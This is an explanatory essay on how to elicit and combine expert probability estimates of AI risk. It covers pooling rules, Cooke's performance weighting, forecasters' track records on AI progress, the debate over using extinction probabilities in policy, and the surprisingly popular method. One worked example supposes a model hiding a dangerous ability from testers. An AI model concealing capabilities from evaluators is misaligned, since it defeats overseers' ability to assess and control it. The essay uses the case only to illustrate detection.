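The model had ten parts to estimate, each at five levels of task difficulty, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The nine made their first estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then made a second set. The team also tried using language models as simulated experts, partly because the process took so much work.

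### Where the nine experts differed

The experts' combined estimates implied that total risk rises steadily as AI becomes able to solve harder tasks. They also implied a small chance of very large losses, which pulled the mean of the resulting distribution above its 75th percentile.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that part of this disagreement reflects real uncertainty about what solving a hard benchmark problem means for actual crime. Part of it may also be arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 70% of the time, two experts who both think AI helps can differ by at most 30 points, but one can expect twice as many attackers and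 the other twenty times as many.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average. They reasoned that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of her range and her distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were clearly less certain when they were far from the average, while for others width and distance were almost unrelated.

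A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because the check assumes, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, that everyone has the same information. An expert who has spent years dealing with ransomware gangs may know things her colleagues don't, and she could be right to give a narrow range far from the average.

A few answers looked incoherent. For one part of the model, an expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the original figure for attackers without it, which implies that AI would hinder them. Murray and colleagues think the expert probably overlooked the original figure. Another expert gave the same estimate for one part at every level of difficulty. This may have been a lapse, or the expert may have thought the benchmark had no bearing on that part of an attack.

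Errors like these are much easier to find in a model with separate parts than in a single percentage for the whole risk, because a reviewer can spot an odd number and ask the expert about it. The totals are still rough, since they come from the nine people who accepted the invitation. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Ask for predictions before the discussion

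Discussion also makes the answers harder to analyse. The two experts in the earlier example each said 80% after a positive result on her own test. Once they compare notes, both correctly say 94%. An analyst who treated these two answers as independent findings would count each test twice, multiplying odds of 16 to 1 by another 16 to 1 to get 99.6%.

Meta-predictions also lose their value after the discussion. Before it, each expert said 80% but expected the other to say 61%, and that gap was a clue that they had separate evidence. Afterward, each correctly expects the other to say 94%, so there is no longer a gap.

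Written feedback has the same effect. Between rounds, the MIT researchers showed panellists charts of everyone's answers. An expert asked to predict her colleagues' answers after seeing such a chart could copy it. For at least one question, the feedback also put an AI-generated summary above the experts' own comments, so many panellists may have read the same few sentences before revising their answers.

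Organisers can avoid the problem by asking for the experts' own answers and their meta-predictions before the first feedback, and storing them separately from the revised answers. Delphi and IDEA both already start with a private estimate, so this adds only one question per item. On a panel with 24 risks and two scenarios, that would still be 48 extra questions for anyone who rated them all, so the organisers could ask for meta-predictions only on the few risks where they most need to know whether the experts' agreement rests on separate evidence.

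## How should differing answers be combined, and should some experts count for more?

The method used to combine the experts' final private estimates into a single number can change the result a great deal. The same replies to AI Impacts' 2024 survey give a median risk of 10% and a mean of about 18%. The gap can be much wider on a small panel whose answers differ by orders of magnitude.

### Four ways to combine five answers

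Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean of their answers is 17.2%, and the median is 5%.

Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each expert's probability to odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, and 60% becomes 1.5. Multiplying the five experts' odds together and taking the fifth root gives pooled odds of about 0.029. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds gives a probability of about 2.8%.

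Extremising moves a pooled answer further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, odds of 0.029 become 0.0049, and the panel's answer falls to 0.5%.

The table shows these results, and what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer becomes 1 in 10 million | Highest answer becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
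| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 25% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| The same, extremised with a power of 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.06% | 1.7% |

If the most sceptical of five experts lowers her estimate a thousandfold, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by three-quarters. If she answers exactly 0%, the geometric mean falls to zero whatever the other four say. Analysts who use it must therefore decide how to treat answers of 0%, which may just be small probabilities that someone rounded down.

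### What each rule takes for granted

The mean suits an organiser who thinks that one of the five experts is right but can't tell which. If each expert has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability is the mean of their answers, 17.2%. The expert who said 60% contributes 12 of those 17.2 points, so the result depends mostly on whether she should be given a one-in-five chance of being right.

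The median makes more sense if extreme answers are likely to be mistaken or symbolic. But it ignores how far the other answers are from it. Even if the expert who answered 60% had found a serious flaw in the safety tests her colleagues rely on, the median would still be 5%.

An organiser who uses the geometric mean of odds treats the experts as having read much the same evidence and made different errors in weighing it, with each error multiplying the odds up or down. This rule also gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after pooling. Suppose all five experts read a report that is four times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. The geometric mean of odds gives 10.3% in either order, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 31% if the experts update first and 45% if the organiser pools first.

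*Dissolving AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines AI risk estimates using the geometric mean of odds. In the discussion below the essay, its author defends this method as a sensible default but accepts that there is a reasonable argument for the simple mean. That seems fair, since the choice depends on why the experts disagree, which we can't tell from their numbers alone.

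Extremising makes sense when experts hold private information. In the earlier example, the two experts who each ran their own test have pooled odds of 4, but the right odds are 16, so the organiser should raise the pooled odds to the power of two. If both had read the same report, the right power would be one, which means no extremising. An organiser who doesn't know how much information the experts share has to estimate the power, and some methods use meta-predictions to do so.

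Pushing an answer away from 50% also assumes that the experts would have said 50% before seeing their private evidence. If they would all have said 1%, a pooled answer of 2.8% means that their evidence points towards danger, and the organiser should push it further up. With the same power of 1.5, it becomes 4.6% instead of 0.5%. Experts don't agree on a starting point for AI catastrophe, so extremising could move the answer in the wrong direction.

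### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Combining answers reduces error because one expert's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. But when experts share teachers, papers and colleagues, their errors tend to be in the same direction and don't cancel.

A formula shows the cost. Suppose that n experts make errors of the same typical size and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has variance σ², the variance of the error in their average is

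σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, the 272 experts of the MIT panel are equivalent to 272/82.3, or about 3.3, independent experts. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because ten experts with this correlation are already equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and no number of experts could be equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

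| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 272 experts | No limit on experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 18.7 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure the correlation, analysts would need to know the experts' errors, which they can't calculate for catastrophe because they don't know the true answer. They can't use the similarity of the answers instead, because experts who all say 10% may all be right.

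The formula can also guide recruitment. If organisers drew the 272 experts equally from two communities, with errors correlated at 0.3 within each community and uncorrelated between them, the panel would be equivalent to about 6.6 independent experts, twice as many as before. Adding a few economists or historians of technology to a panel made up mostly of machine learning researchers might improve it more than adding another hundred machine learning researchers.

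### Cooke's classical model

All the rules so far weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known method for giving some experts more weight. The World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from different foods, and volcanologists on Montserrat have used it for many years.

The method starts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn before the study ends. Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. In an early study, how well experts did on general "almanac" questions didn't predict how well they did on questions about their own work.

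For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the seed questions.

Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose that for one expert the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true values fell outside her 90% ranges, where she should have expected two. To score her, analysts compare the observed shares s with the expected shares p:

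I = Σ s ln(s/p) = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.311.

They multiply this by twice the number of questions, which gives 12.4, and use a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability, about 0.006, is her calibration score. A colleague with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 would score about 0.62.

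Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. It uses the same kind of sum to compare an expert's distribution with a background distribution that the analyst chooses, usually flat or nearly flat. If the answers could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who always gives 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23, and one who always gives 45, 50 and 55 scores about 1.76.

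An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score. If the expert with narrow ranges had a calibration score of 0.006 and the one with wide ranges had 0.62, their weights would be about 0.011 and 0.14, so the expert with wide ranges would count about 13 times as much. Information scores differ by a factor of a few, but calibration scores can differ by a factor of many thousands, so calibration mostly determines the weights.

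Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts can choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. The cut-off also serves to make the weights work like a proper scoring rule. With a suitable one, an expert can maximize her expected weight over many questions only by stating what she believes.

### Does performance weighting work on new questions?

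Experts have done rather badly on seed questions. Of 320 experts in 33 commissioned studies since 2006, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score.

It is difficult to identify that person without a test. In a few studies, analysts asked experts to rate one another, and the experts their colleagues rated highly tended to perform worse. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them did about as well as weighting them equally. These findings are evidence against settling disputes about AI by deferring to the more eminent professor.

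In 26 of the 33 studies, performance weights gave a better combined score than either equal weights or averaging the experts' quantiles. But analysts had used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weighting. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. The target questions rarely get answers in time, so analysts set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the others.

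Analysts have long disputed how to divide the questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this procedure works against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight for the test on that same question.

Later researchers tried every possible division of the questions, more than a million for a set of 20, and found that performance weighting did better overall. It also did better in tests that used 80% of the questions to set the weights. On new questions, however, performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than equally weighted ones. Their combined score was higher because they were much narrower, and so more informative. An organiser who mainly worries about overconfidence could reasonably keep equal weights.

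The nine-person cybersecurity panel could have used seed questions about past ransomware payments or attack rates. For forecasts of extinction, the closest available seed questions are about AI progress over the next few years.

### Who has forecast AI well so far?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and were paid to try to change each other's minds (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the participants on these.

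Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group put on what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

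Across all the questions in their own fields, experts' accuracy was almost the same as superforecasters', so this is a weaker reason to trust the experts than it looks. Experts also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts there less accurate. The median expert forecast that direct air capture plants would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. Superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

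The individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. But the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. So pooling helped, at least on questions where people's errors were different enough to cancel.

Steinhardt ran an earlier test on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, even in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus made the best-calibrated forecasts.

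A less typical group forecast 2025 benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey that the website AI Digest promoted on social media and in its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for one coding benchmark (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for one cybersecurity benchmark (62% against 82%).

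They were much worse at predicting what would happen outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

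Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when he compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including the LEAP panel, of which he is a member. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

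Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but two of his forecasts were still far too low. For example, he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September. His revenue forecast may prove too high. He notes that he and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

These results are good evidence that many forecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, but weaker evidence about general forecasting skill than you would expect from so many questions. Someone who expects fast progress will do well on questions about mathematics, coding and computer-use benchmarks, because the same models drive progress on all three. The formula for correlated experts applies to questions too. If forecasters' errors on 20 benchmark questions have a correlation of 0.5, those questions provide about as much evidence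 as two independent ones.

### Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the long-run risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

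The result may partly reflect the questions available. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from average ones. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

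Epoch AI found something similar among the 421 survey respondents. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work.

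Splitting a long-run estimate into parts shows where a track record can help. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of very capable AI by 2050 at 10% and the chance of catastrophe given such AI at 5%, which multiply to 0.5%. If she has underestimated AI progress for three years running, she has good reason to raise the first estimate, and raising it to 50% would bring her total to 2.5%. But her record on benchmarks doesn't test the second estimate, which depends on whether people can keep control of such systems. For the same reason, the AI company leaders who forecast progress well deserve extra weight on the first estimate but not on the second.

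### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. Their reasons are political as well as statistical. They say a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an unexplained number doesn't provide one.

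They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no such events. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear. The second is to reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers do this for large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics.

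Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is weak support for her personal judgement about extinction risk, because success with elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate tiny risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure F would score better than G would take on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

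Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions, so most of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, F would need only around 100,000 questions under either rule. If the organisers could ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. They could also check the low forecasts directly. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she is probably overestimating, since this would happen to a calibrated forecaster only about 5% of the time.

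Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they say a habit of overestimating rare events can't be detected. Their other objection still holds, because a forecaster who accurately estimates the chances of 1,000 unlikely strikes, storms and bankruptcies may have no special insight into AI.

They also suspect that the errors tend to overstate the risk. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging can't remove a bias that most of the panel shares. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens, which they think encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. This last point is weaker, because under a proper scoring rule the best report is the mean of the range. A forecaster who thinks the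 right figure is equally likely to be 0.001% or 2% should report about 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor still support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build track records. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of estimates of extinction risk, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

### The replies

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This reply largely fails to address their argument. They say they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, but they think p(doom) estimates lack support.

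Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who worked on the persuasion tournament, defends using such probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that numbers make it possible to see who predicts AI progress well and to hold people to account, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. This is a good argument for writing forecasts down, but it is weaker for extinction risk, where short-term accuracy has so far been a poor guide to whom to believe.

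Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, raised what may be the best objection. If the risk is so uncertain, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger? And if good policies should help even when the risk is negligible, shouldn't they also help when it is high? Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But that is a political principle, and someone who thinks the risk may be 10% could accept it for most laws and reject it here.

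Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey, accepts more of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than most people who share her worries. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that excludes hearsay even when it is true. Such rules slow science down, but they let people with different starting beliefs reach agreement. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk itself, but expects that looser standards of evidence in government would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI laws.

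She worries that AI changes too quickly to be assessed as slowly as climate change was. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming human carbon dioxide emissions would cause, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years later. For example, METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk doing their usual tasks without AI.

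Cotra nevertheless thinks researchers could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, partly because they now have so much to test in AI systems. She expects agreement to come from experiments, arguments, and seeing whose predictions come true. Comparing predictions with outcomes will help only if people who disagree about the danger also make different predictions about the next few years, but the forecasters scored so far have mostly made similar ones.

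## How can predictions of other people's answers point to the right one?

Judging experts by their track records requires many questions with known answers. The surprisingly popular method needs only one question, and its answer can be unknown. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed the method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The organisers then choose the answer that was more common than respondents predicted.

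*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) illustrates the method with the question of whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state. Of the respondents, 68% said yes, but on average they expected 89% to say so. "Yes" was less popular than predicted, so the method chooses "no", which is right because the capital is Olympia.

The method works here because people who know that Olympia is Washington's capital can guess that most others will say Seattle, while people who believe it is Seattle don't suspect that a better-informed minority disagrees. "In the majority of cases the expert knows what the non-expert will think," Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind*.

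### The Philadelphia model

Prelec and colleagues explain the method with an idealised model of the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" (The capital is Harrisburg.) Everyone knows that Philadelphia is a large city, and this shared information gives them a common prior of 7/12 that the answer is yes. Each respondent then receives a private signal, which leads her to vote yes or no. If Philadelphia is the capital, 20/21 of people vote yes, and if it isn't, 2/3 do. Respondents know both shares but not which one applies.

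A majority votes yes in either case, so the majority vote says nothing about which case is real. Respondents can still learn something from their own signals. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter's probability that Philadelphia is the capital is

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

The same calculation gives a no voter a probability of 5/6 that Philadelphia isn't the capital. She is more confident because no votes would be very rare if it were.

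To predict the share of yes votes, each respondent averages the two possible shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

- a yes voter predicts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or about 86%
- a no voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or about 71%.

Because the correct answer is no, two-thirds of the respondents vote yes and one-third vote no. On average, they predict that the share of yes votes will be 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or about 81%. The actual share is 67%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

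Subtracting each person's predicted share of yes votes from their own vote, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, also shows how a minority can win. A yes voter contributes 1 − 6/7 = 1/7 towards yes. A no voter contributes 5/7 towards no, five times as much, which is enough to outweigh a two-to-one majority. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* quotes Prelec's rough version of the argument: "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention." The method gives them this attention whether or not they are right, so it depends on such people usually being better informed.

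People seem to use their own views as evidence about others. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted that 30% would.

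### Why confidence is not enough

When Prelec and colleagues asked real respondents the Philadelphia question, the two sides were about equally confident. Weighting votes by confidence, which might seem simpler than asking people to predict other people's votes, therefore left the wrong answer ahead.

They also show that the problem remains with ideal respondents. Their second example is the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They set the prior and the vote shares so that the votes and confidence levels exactly match those in the Philadelphia model.

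| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share that yes voters predict | 6/7 | 1/2 |
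| Yes share that no voters predict | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for both cities, so any rule based only on them would give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong, however many people were asked. The predictions distinguish the two cases, because 67% is less than people expected for Philadelphia and more than they expected for Columbia.

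Prelec and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any set of votes and confidence levels, each possible answer is the right one under some combination of prior and signals. An ordinary survey of AI researchers' probabilities has the same limitation.

### What the theorem guarantees

The central theorem is that, on a question with two possible answers, respondents will on average underestimate the right answer's share of the vote unless everyone votes for it.

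The proof has two steps. People vote for an answer when their evidence makes it likely enough, and such evidence is more common when the answer is true. The right answer therefore gets more votes than it would have got if it had been wrong. Each respondent's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares, so it can't be higher than the actual share, and it is lower unless she is certain of the right answer. (With three or more possible answers, several of them can do better than predicted, so the method needs an extra step.)

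The theorem assumes a common prior, conditional independence and a panel so large that chance does not affect the result. Respondents must also know how common each signal would be under each answer, which is a demanding requirement for a panel on AI risk.

Even if all of this holds, "right" means only the answer best supported by the respondents' evidence. If that evidence is incomplete or misleading, the method can produce a false answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this limit explicit by starting a question about the future with "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not that". A panel might correctly conclude that current evidence favours some AI safety technique, but the technique could still fail for a reason nobody has observed yet.

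The method can still work when respondents reason imperfectly. Suppose that respondents in the Philadelphia model ignore the case they think less likely. Yes voters then predict a yes share of 20/21, and no voters predict 2/3. The average is about 86%, which is still above the actual 67%, so "no" still wins. Respondents who find the prediction too hard and answer 50% are a bigger problem, because they move the result back towards the majority vote. Someone could also cheat by predicting low support for the answer she wants to win, which is one reason to pay people for honest answers.

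### Risks that almost nobody thinks likely

Few experts think extinction from AI is more likely than not. If organisers asked whether it is, nearly everyone would say no and expect everyone else to say no, so the predictions would be of little use. The theorem also covers other cut-offs, so organisers could instead ask whether the probability is above 10%.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that experts put the chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability at 5% before any testing. Each then runs her own test, which is right 80% of the time, as before. A positive result raises her probability to about 17%, and a negative one lowers it to about 1.3%. No expert thinks the model is more likely than not to have the ability, but everyone with a positive result will say that the probability is above 10%.

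| | Share who say "above 10%" | Average prediction of that share |
|---|---|---|
| The model is hiding the ability | 80% | 28.5% |
| The model is not hiding it | 20% | 22.7% |

With a very large panel, the method gives the right answer in both cases. But if the model isn't hiding anything, the margin is less than three percentage points. With 100 experts, there is a 19% chance that 24 or more get a false positive, in which case the method would wrongly point to danger.

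An analyst who knew the test's error rates wouldn't make this mistake. She would expect about 80 positive results from a model with the hidden ability and about 20 from a model without it, and 24 is much closer to 20. The surprisingly popular method uses only the direction of the gap between votes and predictions, so it treats a gap of one point like a gap of 50. This matters for AI risk, where panels are often small and a false alarm could do serious harm.

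### The first experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items whose answers they knew.

| Task | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a state's largest city is its capital | Three groups, of 51, 32 and 33 people, at MIT and Princeton | 150 |
| Judge general knowledge statements true or false | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Judge from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
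| Judge whether an artwork's price is above $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students | 180 |

Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but this last difference could easily be due to chance.

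The method did best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. These questions suited it unusually well because in most states the largest city is not the capital, so anyone who knew the right answer could easily guess the mistake others would make.

On general knowledge, the method made only 14% fewer errors. Prelec and colleagues point out that the average predicted split was between 40% and 60% for 81% of these items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are that close to even, the method will rarely overturn a majority. The economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT News that if respondents have no useful knowledge of what others think and guess 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's.

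The online workers may have guessed 50% because they knew little about each other. A researcher who has argued about AI risk with her colleagues for years should do better, at least when predicting those colleagues' answers.

The art study is a closer parallel to AI risk, because it involved rare cases that experts tended to dismiss. Most art sells for less than $30,000, so a professional who doesn't recognise a piece will sensibly guess that it is cheap. A majority vote counts this shared information once for every voter. For a $100,000 artwork, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

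The researchers also simulated ideal respondents to see how large a test has to be. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majority votes 86% of the time, which left little room for improvement. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, the surprisingly popular method showed a statistically significant advantage in only about 40% of simulated studies, even though it was the better method by construction. A single small study that finds no advantage is therefore weak evidence against the method.

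### Tests on events that had not happened yet

Forecasting is harder than naming a state capital, because some respondents already know the capital but nobody knows the result of a future event. Lee and colleagues ran the first test on real forecasts, using all 256 regular-season games of the 2017 National Football League (NFL) season. Each week they paid 100 online workers to pick the winners and to predict how many others would agree with them.

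They based their main analysis on the workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", an average of 18 a week. They chose this group after looking at the data, and the method did much worse when they included everyone. They first reported 174 correct predictions, slightly more than a majority vote of the same people. After another researcher spotted errors, they reduced the figure to 170 in their *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, which put it slightly below the majority vote's 172.5. (A tie counts as half a correct prediction.)

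The method succeeded in one of their examples and failed in another. Before Seattle played Philadelphia, 42% of the self-rated experts chose Seattle, while the average prediction was that 34% would. The method therefore chose Seattle against the majority, and Seattle won. Before Cleveland played Pittsburgh, 22% chose Cleveland and the average prediction was 20%, so the method chose Cleveland, but Pittsburgh won. On a panel of 18 people, a gap of two percentage points is less than half of one person's vote.

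*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three more tests, all preregistered. Forecasters predicted football games, races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and basketball games. They also took a quiz on the subject so the researchers could identify experts without relying on self-reports. The basketball forecasters came mostly from online fan and betting forums and scored so much higher than ordinary students that the researchers treated the whole group as experts.

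The table gives the number of correct predictions in all four tests. The last column shows the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight, which used past results and polls.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 football games, 2017 | Self-rated experts | 172.5 | 170 | 164.5 |
| 216 football games, 2018 | Everyone | 116.5 | 111 | 134 |
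| 216 football games, 2018 | Experts by quiz score | 127.5 | 130 | 134 |
| 110 election races, 2018 | Everyone | 87 | 88 | 95 |
| 110 election races, 2018 | Self-rated experts | 85 | 79 | 95 |
| 110 election races, 2018 | Experts by quiz score | 87.5 | 91 | 95 |
| 465 basketball games, 2019 | Everyone (mostly keen fans) | 306.5 | 313 | 317 |

The surprisingly popular method narrowly beat the majority vote in all three groups whose knowledge the researchers had tested. Across these groups, it got 534 of 791 events right, while the majority vote got 521.5. That is about 5% fewer errors, compared with 21.3% fewer in the original experiments. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, which seems right for differences this small.

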